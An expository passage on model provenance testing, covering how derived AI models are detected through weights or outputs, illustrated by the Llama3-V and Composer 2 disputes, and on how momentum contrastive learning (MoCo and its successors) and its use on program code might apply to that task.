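# Momentum contrastive learning for detecting derived AI models without labelled pairs

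## The problem of recognising a derived model

Model provenance testing is the task of deciding whether one AI model is derived from another. A derived model is one made from another model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. The owner of a protected model, the original, may need such a test after finding a suspect model on the market that behaves similarly. Momentum contrastive learning trains a network to match altered versions of the same thing without human labels. It has worked well on images and program code, but nobody seems to have published a system that applies it to whole models.

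A dispute from 2024 illustrates the evidence available to a model's owner. On May 29, a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that handles both images and text, and said it could be trained for only $500. Users on social media soon noticed a resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that they found a very similar structure, very similar code with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), including special symbols that the Chinese team had newly defined. ModelBest then pointed out that Llama3-V could read characters from ancient bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as its own model. ModelBest's researchers had spent months scanning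 and annotating these characters and had never published the data. The students conceded that "our architecture is very similar", as Peng reported in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, and withdrew the model.

The matching code and tokenizer are weaker evidence than the shared mistakes, because they can be copied without the model. *Stanford AI Team Apologizes For Plagiarizing Chinese University's Model* (Sun, 2024) notes that both models were built on Llama 3, Meta's open model, so a fair amount of their similarity was innocent. Shared mistakes on unpublished data are hard to explain without copying, but they don't show whether someone took the model itself or trained another model on its answers. ModelBest was lucky to have such data, and an owner without it needs a more general comparison.

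A derived model is also not necessarily stolen. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* recounts how a developer found out within hours, without comparing any models, by intercepting the tool's network traffic and reading a model identifier that contained the word "kimi". Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. If Cursor had renamed the model, outsiders would have had little evidence beyond its behaviour, and even a perfect test of descent would not have shown whether Cursor had a licence.

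### What a copy keeps

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from an existing model's weights. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) counts continued pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning as fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model keeps the original's architecture, and its weights are usually close to the original's.

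How far a derived model moves from its base depends on how much training follows. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a large, mostly code dataset, then large-scale reinforcement learning that updated every parameter. By Cursor's account, the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. *Neural Lineage* (Yu and Wang, 2024) points out that much of the research on model piracy treats fine-tuning as an attack, often with minimal learning rates and few passes over the data, whereas ordinary developers fine-tune a model to make it good at something new. A test that recognises a derived model after such light fine-tuning might still miss one trained as heavily as Composer 2.

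Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them, so the merged model keeps a diluted share of each source. Enough dilution can defeat detection. *SELF* (2025), a method that compares weights, separated related from unrelated models almost perfectly on LeafBench, a benchmark of 65 models from seven base models. Its main failure was dot-v2.7, which had taken in only a minimal share of TinyLlama's weights, and the other methods in the comparison missed it too. Whether an owner should care about so small a share is debatable, and the usual definitions don't settle the question because they are all-or-nothing. For example, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) defines the task as a function of two models that returns 1 for descent and 0 otherwise.

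Compression comes in two common forms. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the copy keeps all the weights in rounded form. Pruning deletes some of the weights, or whole layers.

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, usually without access to the teacher's weights. OpenAI accused Moonshot of this in September 2026, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). The student need not share the teacher's architecture or any of its weights. It does keep some of the teacher's response patterns, which Huang and colleagues expect to show mainly on the kind of task that the distillation data covered. If the student started as a third party's open model, comparing weights will correctly trace it to that third party but reveal nothing about the teacher.

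The main distinction among derived models is whether they inherit weights. Fine-tuned, merged, quantised and pruned copies do, but distilled students inherit only outputs, so even improved methods of comparing weights will not detect them.

A source model and everything derived from it make up a family. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) call two models related if they are the same underlying model or if derivation links them, and unrelated otherwise, however similar their architecture, training or performance. Families can nest, which complicates detection. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 both belonged to the Llama 3 family whatever the outcome of the dispute, but ModelBest needed to know whether one came from the other. Huang and colleagues found that fingerprints designed for text models tend to confuse image-and-text models that merely contain the same language model.

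### Kinds of evidence and the access they need

An investigator can compare models' weights, internal activations or outputs. Comparing weights requires the file that contains them. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input, and reading them in practice requires the same file. Some methods use gradients, which measure how a model's results respond to small changes in its weights or inputs, and computing them exactly also requires internal access. Researchers call this white-box access. Comparing outputs requires only black-box access, which is the ability to send the model inputs and read its responses.

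Black-box access varies between services. Some return a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), while others return only text. Zhang and colleagues assume access to the source model's next-token scores but only to text from the suspect model, which is sensible because owners can always inspect their own models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) considers a setting with even less access. Alice has trained a model, Bob uses a derivative of it to write text, and Alice may be able to query Bob's model or may have only the text.

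A model's outputs are weaker evidence of derivation than its weights. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison in which methods that use the weights were nearly perfect, while black-box methods were less reliable. They argue that the non-linear functions inside a network remove information about the weights before it reaches the output. That is plausible, but their formal proof covers only a single simplified unit, and it compares outputs with gradients rather than with weights. The gap in reliability is a problem because outsiders cannot inspect the weights of a model that a company sells only as an online service.

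The simplest way to compare two models' outputs is to count how often they agree. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send both models the same random prompts and measure the share of replies whose first token matches. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model will finish in the same way. Unrelated models also agree on some prompts, so no particular share proves descent. The researchers therefore also measure agreement with control models, which are known to be unrelated, to learn how much agreement arises by chance.

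Unrelated models can agree on many answers. On 40 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its own instruction-tuned version 32 times, and the same answer as Qwen3-1.7B, a similarly named model that they count as unrelated, 21 times. Blind guessing among four options would produce about 10 matches, and much of the excess presumably comes from questions that both models get right. The researchers then picked 40 questions on which Qwen-2.5-7B firmly gave a wrong answer that few unrelated models shared. This change of questions alone raised agreement to 39 with the related model and lowered it to 10 with the unrelated one.

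All of these comparisons are passive fingerprints, which use traits the model already has. An encoder trained by momentum contrast would be one too. A watermark, by contrast, is a mark the owner plants in advance. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an extra term in the training objective that adjusts chosen weights so that a preset string of bits can be read from them with a secret key. Watermarks can provide clear evidence, but they can't identify copies of a model that was released unmarked. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) skews the teacher's choice of tokens so that any student trained on them picks up a detectable bias. Despite the name, this is effectively a watermark, because the owner has to switch it on before the copying starts.

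### Measuring similarity

The share of matching tokens is a training-free fingerprint, a similarity score computed by a fixed formula. The alternative is to train an encoder, a network that turns an input into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called an embedding. The input might be a model's weights or its answers to a set of questions. If training goes well, relatives end up with embeddings that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are:

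cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. This invented example uses vectors with two entries, although real embeddings often have hundreds. P is a protected model, D1 and D2 are derived from it, and the other three models are unrelated to it and to one another.

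| Model | Embedding | Cosine similarity to P |
|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 4) | 1.00 |
| D1, derived | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| D2, derived | (0, 5) | 0.80 |
| U1, unrelated | (5, 0) | 0.60 |
| U2, unrelated | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| U3, unrelated | (−4, 3) | 0.00 |

AUROC (or AUC) is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated pair, and chance gives 0.5. The two related scores and three unrelated scores here make six comparisons. The related score is higher in five of them and lower in one, D2 against U2, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report 0.967 over 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and *SELF* reached 0.986 on LeafBench. AUROC measures how well the scores rank pairs, but it doesn't determine the threshold for an accusation.

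Recall@1 is how often the top search result is the correct match. It suits the task of picking a child model's parent from a set of candidates, which Yu and Wang separate from the yes-or-no question of piracy. Suppose the candidates are P, U1, U2 and U3. A search with D2 correctly returns P, but a search with D1 returns U2, because D1's cosine similarity is 0.97 to U2 and only 0.96 to P. One search in two succeeds, so Recall@1 is 0.5, although the same vectors gave an AUROC of 0.83 and D1 had looked like the easier copy to recognise. A search also returns a top result when the true parent is missing from the candidates, so a method with a good Recall@1 can still produce false accusations.

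### Three meanings of "without labelled pairs"

An encoder has to learn from examples of what belongs together, and people can mean quite different things when they call a method label-free.

In its weakest sense, "without labelled pairs" means that no person labels whether two items match. Most of the methods discussed so far meet this condition, which excludes very little because a computer can often supply the answer. For example, two crops of one photograph show the same scene, so no annotator needs to confirm that they match.

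In a stricter sense, "without labelled pairs" means that training uses no known real-world parent–child pairs, such as those identified by notes on model-hosting sites that name the base of a fine-tuned model. These records can be missing or false, and developers who want to hide a model's origin have reason to omit them. Yu and Wang built one detector that needs no such pairs and one that trains on them. The first, a learning-free method, approximates how fine-tuning would have changed a candidate parent and checks how close the result is to the child. The second is a neural network that learns from parents and children whose relation is already known. It was more accurate, so labels are worth using where they exist.

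In its strictest sense, "without labelled pairs" also rules out derivatives that the owner makes to serve as training examples. The owner can fine-tune, prune and quantise the protected model many times without annotators or public records, but each copy has a known parent, which amounts to a label. Making the copies also takes computing time, and the encoder sees only the kinds of alteration that the owner thought to try. Without such copies, both halves of a matching pair would have to come from a single model, for example as two separate batches of its answers, and what the encoder learns from these pairs might not carry over to derived models it has never seen.

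These meanings of "label-free" concern only training. To calculate an AUROC, a researcher has to know which pairs of models are related, and control models are useful only if they are unrelated. Even a method that is label-free in the strictest sense needs some models of known ancestry to test whether it works.

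## How momentum contrast trains an encoder without labels

Momentum contrast, or MoCo, makes each matching pair from a single item. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) developed the method for photographs. A view is an altered version of an item, such as a crop of a photograph with its colours shifted. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair, and views of different photographs form a negative pair.

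An encoder trained only to match positive pairs could do so perfectly by giving every photograph the same embedding, but it would then be useless for telling photographs apart. Researchers call this failure collapse. MoCo avoids it by training the encoder to pick out the matching view from among tens of thousands of others. The difficulty is supplying that many without running out of memory.

### One training step

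MoCo uses two encoders with the same architecture and starting weights. Training adjusts the query encoder directly. The key encoder is a momentum encoder, meaning its weights are a slow moving average of the query encoder's. In the original experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one training step went as follows.

1. The program took a batch of 256 photographs and made two views of each. For each view it cropped a random region to 224 × 224 pixels and applied random changes of colour, horizontal flips and conversion to greyscale.
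2. The query encoder turned one view into an embedding called the query, q. The key encoder turned the other view into the positive key, k₊. Each embedding had 128 entries and a length of 1, so the dot product of two embeddings was also their cosine similarity.
3. The program compared each query with its positive key and with the keys in a queue, a store of 65,536 embeddings from recent batches that served as negatives. A loss called InfoNCE measured how clearly the positive key stood out.
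4. Back-propagation calculated how each weight in the query encoder affected the loss, and the optimiser changed those weights to reduce it. The key encoder received no gradients.
5. The key encoder's weights moved slightly towards the query encoder's new weights.
6. The 256 new keys joined the queue, and the 256 oldest left it.

The loss for one query is

L = −log [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / τ) ]

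The sum runs over the positive key and all K negatives. The temperature, τ, was 0.07. The momentum update in step 5 is

θₖ ← m θₖ + (1 − m) θ_q

Here θₖ stands for the key encoder's weights and θ_q for the query encoder's. The momentum coefficient, m, was 0.999, so each step moved the key encoder's weights a thousandth of the way toward the query encoder's.

The key encoder needs this separate rule because training it by back-propagation would mean sending gradients through every item in the queue, which would take too much memory.

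### The loss in numbers

InfoNCE treats each comparison as a multiple-choice question in which one of K + 1 keys matches the query. It converts the similarities between the query and the keys into probabilities, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the matching key's probability. If all 65,537 keys were equally similar to the query, the loss would be about 11.1. The loss approaches 0 as the matching key's probability approaches 1.

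Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.8 to its positive key and similarities of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 to three negatives. Dividing each by 0.07 and taking the exponential gives about 91,911 for the positive key and 17.4, 4.2 and 0.2 for the negatives. The positive key gets 99.98% of the total, so the loss is only about 0.0002 and the encoder learns almost nothing from this query.

A fourth negative with a similarity of 0.75 has an exponential of about 44,994, which cuts the positive key's share to 67% and raises the loss to about 0.40. Each negative pushes the query away in proportion to its exponential, so the new one pushes about 2,600 times as hard as the negative with a similarity of 0.2. The imbalance is this large because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 0.2, the loss would be about 0.09 without the fourth negative and 0.63 with it, and the fourth negative would push only about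 16 times as hard as the next closest.

Most of the learning therefore comes from negatives that resemble the query, which researchers call hard negatives. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, says contrastive methods need so many negatives because a random sample has to be large to include enough hard ones. Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, selected hard negatives deliberately, but left out the very closest because some of them might belong with the query. If the negative at 0.75 came from a relative of the query's item, for example, the loss would train the encoder to separate things that belong together. Their selection method improved accuracy by two to five percentage points in each of three contrastive methods, including MoCo. They had to tighten the selection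 gradually because an untrained encoder is poor at identifying hard negatives.

### Stale keys

Each key stays fixed while it is in the queue, but training keeps updating the encoders. Older keys therefore come from older versions of the key encoder, and a query may differ from one of them partly because of the key's age. With batches of 256 and a queue of 65,536 keys, the oldest key is 256 training steps old.

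The momentum update limits this staleness. After n steps, the key encoder's old weights make up a share mⁿ of its current ones, and the rest comes from the query encoder's weights during those steps. At m = 0.999, the weights that encoded the oldest key, 256 steps earlier, still have a share of about 77% (0.999²⁵⁶), whereas at m = 0.9 their share would be almost zero.

Kaiming He and colleagues tested several values of m by training encoders on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs without their labels. To score each encoder, they froze it, used the labels to train a single linear layer on top, and measured how often the combined model assigned new photographs to the correct class out of 1,000. These runs used a shorter queue of 4,096 keys, in which the oldest key is only 16 steps old. The table shows the results for each value of m and the share of old weights it preserves.

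| m | Share kept after 16 steps (queue of 4,096) | Share kept after 256 steps (queue of 65,536) | ImageNet accuracy with the shorter queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | training failed |
| 0.9 | 19% | about 0% | 55.2% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 8% | 57.8% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 77% | 59.0% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 97% | 58.9% |

At m = 0 the key encoder is a copy of the query encoder, and the loss oscillated without settling. Accuracy rose with the share of old weights, up to m = 0.999. The drop at 0.9999 is too small to interpret with confidence, although a key encoder that changes too slowly would lag behind the query encoder. A value such as 0.99 looks tolerable here, but it might do worse with the full queue, where the weights from the time of the oldest key would contribute only 8% of the key encoder's current weights.

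### Memory banks and larger batches

A memory bank, one of the two main alternatives to MoCo as a source of negatives, stores an embedding of every item in the dataset and refreshes each one when its item next comes up in training. One pass through ImageNet in batches of 256 takes about 5,000 steps, so many embeddings are thousands of steps old. In He and colleagues' comparison, the memory bank reached 58.0% accuracy and MoCo 60.6%, both with 65,536 negatives, which is consistent with their view that stale embeddings reduce accuracy. A memory bank also grows with the dataset, whereas the length of MoCo's queue can be set independently of the dataset's size.

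End-to-end training takes its negatives from the current batch, so none of its keys are stale, and it sends gradients through both encoders. It performed about as well as MoCo with the same small number of negatives. However, a machine with eight 32-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) could handle at most 1,024 photographs per batch, which limited the negatives to 1,023. All three methods improved with more negatives, but by less and less. MoCo's accuracy rose only from 59.0% to 60.6% when the queue grew from 4,096 keys to 65,536.

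In *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2020) compared the memory use and training time of MoCo and end-to-end training on eight smaller GPUs. With batches of 256, MoCo used 5.0 gigabytes of memory per GPU and took 53 hours, while end-to-end training used 7.4 gigabytes and took 65 hours. They estimated that end-to-end training with batches of 4,096 would need 93 gigabytes per GPU. The queue's main benefit was therefore practical, since it allowed training with many negatives on a modest machine.

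These scores are all out of date. In 2019, 60.6% was the best result for a label-free method with a network of that size, and the same type of network trained on ImageNet's labels reached about 76.5%. Scardecchia lists 86.5% for the later label-free method DINOv2, which used a far larger network and more data. The old scores are still useful for comparing designs under equal conditions, but classification accuracy is an imperfect guide to performance on other tasks. Chen, Fan and colleagues got lower accuracy from adding blur to MoCo's views than from giving the encoder a better output layer (63.4% against 66.2%), but the encoder trained with blur was better at detecting objects. None of these scores measures how well an encoder would match AI models.

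### A shortcut through batch normalisation

An encoder can achieve a low loss without learning what its designers intended. MoCo's encoders used batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks that rescales activations using their mean and variance across the batch. This makes each photograph's embedding depend slightly on the other photographs in the batch. Since a query and its positive key came from the same batch, their embeddings could share a trace of that batch's statistics, which the older keys in the queue lacked. The encoder could then match the query to its key using this trace instead of the photograph's content.

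He and colleagues found that the loss fell easily but the embeddings were poor. They offered leaked batch statistics only as a possible explanation, but the remedy they based on it worked. Each GPU normalised its own share of the batch, so they shuffled the photographs before dividing them among the GPUs for the key encoder and restored the order afterwards. They kept the original order for the query encoder. A query and its positive key then got their statistics from different groups of photographs, which removed the shortcut.

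An encoder for AI models could exploit any feature that the two views of a pair share by accident. Suppose each view is a set of a model's answers, and both sets for a given model come from the same server with the same formatting. The encoder might learn to recognise the formatting, reach a very low loss and then fail on a copy that runs elsewhere. The training loss would not reveal this problem, so developers would have to test the encoder on pairs whose views don't share such accidental features.

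### What later methods kept

MoCo's momentum encoder has lasted better than its other main device, the queue. MoCo v2, which Chen, Fan and colleagues introduced in the same 2020 paper, still had both. It borrowed two improvements from SimCLR, an end-to-end method. The first was a projection head, a small extra network that sits on top of the encoder during training and is discarded afterwards. The second was stronger alteration of the views, in this case the added blur. With the new head, the best temperature rose from about 0.1 to 0.2. With batches of 256 and equal training time, MoCo v2 reached 67.5% and SimCLR 61.9%. SimCLR needed batches of 8,192 to reach 66.6%.

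In *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Chen, Xie and He (2021) dropped the queue from MoCo v3 but kept the momentum encoder. They used batches of 4,096, took the negatives from the same batch and found that a queue added little at that size. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points, from 76.5% at m = 0.99 to 74.3% at m = 0, whereas the original MoCo failed outright at m = 0. MoCo v3 probably still works at that setting because all the keys in a batch come from the same version of the encoder, so none are stale. The momentum encoder must then help in some other way, perhaps by giving the query encoder a steadier target.

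Large batches could also reduce accuracy by making training unstable. In shorter training runs, accuracy rose from 71.5% with batches of about 1,000 to 72.6% with about 2,000, then fell to 69.7% with about 6,000. The runs didn't crash and 69.7% looks respectable, so a researcher without the other runs for comparison could easily miss the problem.

BYOL, published in 2020, uses no negatives. Its main encoder, with a small additional network called a predictor, learns to reproduce the momentum encoder's embedding of another view of the same photograph. Scardecchia recounts how later experiments showed that the essential step in preventing collapse is blocking gradients from reaching the encoder that supplies the targets, not using a momentum encoder, as researchers first thought. Averaging the target encoder's weights mainly makes the targets steadier and the embeddings better. Momentum also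 helps methods that use negatives. *Divide and Contrast* (2021) reports that SimCLR performed about as well as BYOL when given a momentum encoder and a larger projection head, with no queue or predictor.

*Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which has neither a queue nor a contrastive loss. The paper calls the main encoder the student and the momentum encoder the teacher. DINO is a form of distillation in which the teacher is a running average of the student rather than a separately trained model. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same photograph. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running average so that no single output dominates, and sharpening uses a low temperature to keep the outputs from becoming uniform.

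DINO's accuracy depends heavily on how the teacher follows the student. The researchers tested each version by classifying photographs from their nearest neighbours among the embeddings. A teacher that copied the student at every step scored 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A teacher that used the student's weights from the previous pass through the data scored 66.6%, and one that used a moving average of the student's weights scored 72.8%. The averaged teacher also outperformed the student throughout training, which gave the student a better model to imitate. Caron and colleagues conclude that the momentum encoder's role here differs from its role in MoCo, where it kept the queue consistent. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine and colleagues, 2023) also separates the methods, classing MoCo as contrastive and BYOL and DINO as teacher–student.

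One of DINO's tests was copy detection, a task similar to finding derived models. The encoder must recognise images after distortions such as blurring, insertions, or printing and scanning. Caron and colleagues mixed the originals and their copies with 10,000 unrelated images and ranked candidates by cosine similarity. DINO's best encoder scored 85.5 for mean average precision, a measure that reaches 100 when true matches always rank first. MultiGrain, a model designed to retrieve particular objects, scored 82.5. Training with a momentum encoder and no labels can therefore produce embeddings that identify altered copies, at least of images. Some of the distortions resembled DINO's own training views, which included blur, so the result is weaker evidence about alterations an encoder has never seen.

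The moving-average teacher is still in use. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters with a constant momentum coefficient, batches of 4,096 images and no queue. They also used earlier versions of the teacher as a reference to repair fine detail that the embeddings lost during long training. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes the same kind of teacher in its account of the DINO family, and *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026) applies one to electron-microscope data. *ASMIL* (2026), by contrast, uses labels to train a classifier for microscope slides, and its moving-average network only steadies which parts of a slide the classifier attends to.

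### When a queue is still worth having

Queues are still used when limited memory keeps batches small. In *Masked Topology Modeling for Self-Supervised Learning on Parametric CAD*, Jiang and Jang (2026) trained an encoder on computer-aided design files, which describe solid objects by their exact surfaces and edges. Each GPU processed 64 objects at a time, so a query had only about 63 negatives in its batch. A queue of 16,384 keys provided roughly 250 times as many. They used the same momentum coefficient (0.999) and temperature (0.07) as the original MoCo.

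They also accumulated gradients over many small batches before each weight update, for an effective batch size of 2,048. Gradient accumulation makes updates smoother but doesn't give each query more negatives, because the loss is computed separately for each small batch. A larger batch can replace a queue only if the loss can compare all its items at once.

To make positive pairs, Jiang and Jang altered each object in ways that an engineer might, for example by drilling a hole or rounding an edge, and then paired two altered versions of the same object. This is closer to pairing two derivatives of one AI model than to pairing two crops of a photograph. With only ten labelled objects per class, pretraining raised accuracy at identifying the parts of an object from 60.4% to 89.7%. However, pretraining combined the contrastive loss with two other objectives, and no experiment tested the queue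 separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

A queue is therefore worth considering when the loss needs many negatives and memory limits a batch to dozens or hundreds of items. The MoCo v3 results suggest leaving it out when batches hold thousands of items. Small batches can also work without a queue. In short runs, DINO, which uses no negatives, scored 57.9% with batches of 128 and 59.9% with batches of 1,024. Negatives have an added benefit for model provenance, though, because they directly train the encoder to separate unrelated models that look alike, which are the models most likely to cause false accusations.

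The queue also has to be short compared with the dataset. MoCo's queue held about 5% of ImageNet's training photographs, so it rarely contained another view of the query's own photograph. The LeafBench benchmark has only 65 models. If each training item were a view of one of those models, a queue of 65,536 items would hold about 1,000 views of each, and the loss would push every query away from earlier views of the same model.

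## Results of momentum contrast on program code

Program code is the closest precedent for the problem of derived models. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs, and the same function can produce very different machine code depending on the compiler, its settings and the type of processor. People also edit source code in ways that change its appearance but not what it does. Security researchers often have to match the compiled or edited code to its source. For example, when someone finds a flaw in a popular library, researchers need to know which products contain a compiled copy of it, and they usually have only the products' machine code.

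A model's owner has a known original and a large pool of candidates that may include altered versions of it. Several research groups have used momentum contrast to train encoders for a similar task in code, finding altered versions of a known program.

### Edited source code

Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied MoCo to JavaScript functions in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*. Their method, ContraCode, trained on about 1.8 million functions from GitHub. Only 81,487 of these had both a name and a written description. ContraCode needed neither, so it could use over 20 times as much data as a method that required both.

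To make views, the researchers used compiler tools that read a function and write out a different version in the same language. The 11 transformations included renaming variables, changing the layout, deleting code that has no effect and inserting code that does nothing. Ten are certain to preserve the function's behaviour, but the eleventh can change it because it keeps only a sample of the lines. The researchers applied a random selection of the transformations to each function up to 20 times, and 89% of the functions yielded more than one distinct version. Two versions of one function formed a positive pair, and a queue supplied more than 100,000 negatives.

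The transformations had to be varied enough to make matching difficult. With fewer transformations, training converged faster because the two versions looked more alike, but the encoder was less useful. In one test, the researchers adapted the encoder to predict each variable's data type. Leaving out the transformations that restructure code lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 50.7%, while leaving out renaming lowered it only to 51.9%.

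The test closest to model provenance used 274 programs that people had written to solve 33 programming problems. The task was to tell whether two programs solved the same problem, using only the cosine similarity of their embeddings. The researchers then repeated the test with an attack that generated 4 or 16 altered versions of one program in each pair and kept the version that caused the largest error. The table gives the AUROC in each case. RoBERTa here means a network of the same design trained to fill in hidden tokens.

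| Method | Unaltered programs | Worst of 4 versions | Worst of 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity, no network | 0.696 | 0.316 | 0.121 |
| Untrained network | 0.723 | 0.227 | 0.031 |
| RoBERTa | 0.740 | 0.258 | 0.045 |
| ContraCode | 0.757 | 0.650 | 0.583 |
| ContraCode and RoBERTa combined | 0.794 | 0.378 | 0.101 |

A score far below 0.5 means that unrelated pairs usually looked more alike than related ones. This can happen because the attack altered both kinds of pair, presumably making related programs look less alike and unrelated ones more alike.

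ContraCode performed far better than the other methods under attack, although 0.583 is only slightly better than chance. On the unaltered programs, its advantage over an untrained network was just 0.034. It probably helped more under attack because the attack used the same kinds of transformation as the training, whereas the unaltered programs differed in other ways. Two people who solve the same problem may choose different algorithms, and none of ContraCode's transformations turns one algorithm into another. Robustness to the alterations used in training therefore may not extend to natural variation.

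A good score on natural variation does not guarantee robustness. Training on both objectives gave the best result on unaltered programs but lost almost all of ContraCode's resistance to attack. An encoder for AI models would need separate tests on ordinary derived models and on copies altered to avoid detection.

These results don't show that MoCo was the best way to train the encoder. *Evaluation of Contrastive Learning with Various Code Representations for Code Clone Detection* (Zubkov, Spirin and colleagues, 2022) compared MoCo with SimCLR and with SwAV, which assigns embeddings to clusters and uses no negatives. The researchers trained all three on known matches, so the experiment used labels. One task was to match programs by different people that implement the same algorithm. The other was to detect simulated plagiarism, which the researchers created by applying up to nine alterations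 to a program, such as renaming variables or replacing one kind of loop with another.

The best encoder represented each program as a graph of its structure and data flow. With this encoder, MoCo's mean average precision on the first task was 52.2, behind SimCLR at 55.8 and SwAV at 55.2. On plagiarism, MoCo and SimCLR tied at about 59 and SwAV scored 56.2. MoCo's advantage was stability, as it was the only method that trained successfully on both tasks when the encoder was a BERT model, which reads code as plain text. With BERT, SimCLR scored 35.4 on the first task but 1.2 on plagiarism. Zubkov and colleagues suggest that the queue helped, since their single GPU limited batches to 80 programs while the queue held 15,360 embeddings.

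How the code was represented affected scores more than the training method did. Switching from text to graphs raised MoCo's score from 32.2 to 52.2 on the first task and from 44.7 to 59.0 on plagiarism.

The choice of negatives also determined what the encoder learned. In the first plagiarism experiments, each batch mixed solutions to different problems, and the encoders did well on the training data but poorly on new programs. The researchers concluded that the encoders were learning to recognise what a program did, which was enough to separate the solutions in a batch but not to distinguish a copy from an independent solution to the same problem. They fixed this by filling each batch with solutions to a single problem. They also changed the loss so that copies of the same program in a batch would not count as negatives for one another. For AI models, the equivalent negatives would be unrelated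 models with the same size, architecture and purpose as the query. With easier negatives, the encoder might learn only to recognise a model's type.

*TransformCode* (Xian, Huang and colleagues, 2023) renames all of a program's variables to var1, var2 and so on before encoding it, both in training and in use, so the encoder doesn't have to learn to ignore names. It creates views by altering the program's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, and trains with a queue and a momentum encoder. One of the alterations exchanges randomly chosen statements. Xian and colleagues count this as preserving meaning, but the order of statements often matters, so the programs in some positive pairs may not be equivalent.

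### Compiled code and the value of the queue

Compilation alters code more drastically than most editing does. In *CEBin*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder to match compiled functions, using two compiled versions of the same source function as each positive pair. Nobody had to judge whether the two matched, because whoever compiles a function knows its source. For AI models, the equivalent would be derivatives that the owner makes on purpose.

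The researchers fine-tuned a language model that had been pre-trained on machine code, using a momentum encoder and a queue of 8,192 embeddings. They used eight GPUs and batches of 128 functions. They estimated that training with as many negatives but no queue would have taken about 512 GPUs.

They also tested the length of the queue separately, which few studies of code have done. The task was to find a function's match in a pool of 10,000. The hardest version matched code compiled at level O0, which applies almost no optimisation, with code compiled at O3, which rewrites it heavily to run faster. Recall@1 rose from 0.337 with 2 embeddings in the queue to 0.709 with 8,192. In the easier comparison of O2 with O3, it rose from 0.647 with 2 embeddings to 0.887 with 4,096. These gains are much larger than those in the original MoCo experiments on photographs, partly because the smallest queue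 in those experiments already held 4,096 keys.

Lengthening the queue beyond about 1,000 embeddings brought only small gains, and queues longer than 8,192 slightly reduced average performance. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to stale embeddings, which is plausible given their momentum coefficient of 0.99. With batches of 128, the oldest embedding in a queue of 8,192 is 64 steps old, and the weights that produced it still make up about 53% of the current key encoder. In a queue of 65,536, the longest they tried, the oldest embedding is 512 steps old and the share is below 1%. With a coefficient of 0.999, that share would have been about 60%, so the best length they found may not apply to other settings. False negatives could also have contributed, because software projects often copy functions from one another and a longer queue is more likely to contain an unrecognised copy of the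 query.

*CEBin* also compares two training sets. One covers 1,612 software projects but only one type of processor and one compiler, while the other covers only seven projects but six types of processor and eight compiler versions. Systems trained on each were tested on a third dataset, Trex. When the matching functions differed only in optimisation level, the system trained on more projects did better, with a Recall@1 of 0.934 against 0.906. When they differed in processor type, it did worse, with 0.784 against 0.882. A wide variety of functions therefore helped with a kind of alteration the system had seen in training, but didn't make up for never having seen another kind. If the same holds for AI models, an encoder trained on fine-tuned copies of a thousand different models might still do poorly on pruned ones.

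### Searching a large pool in two stages

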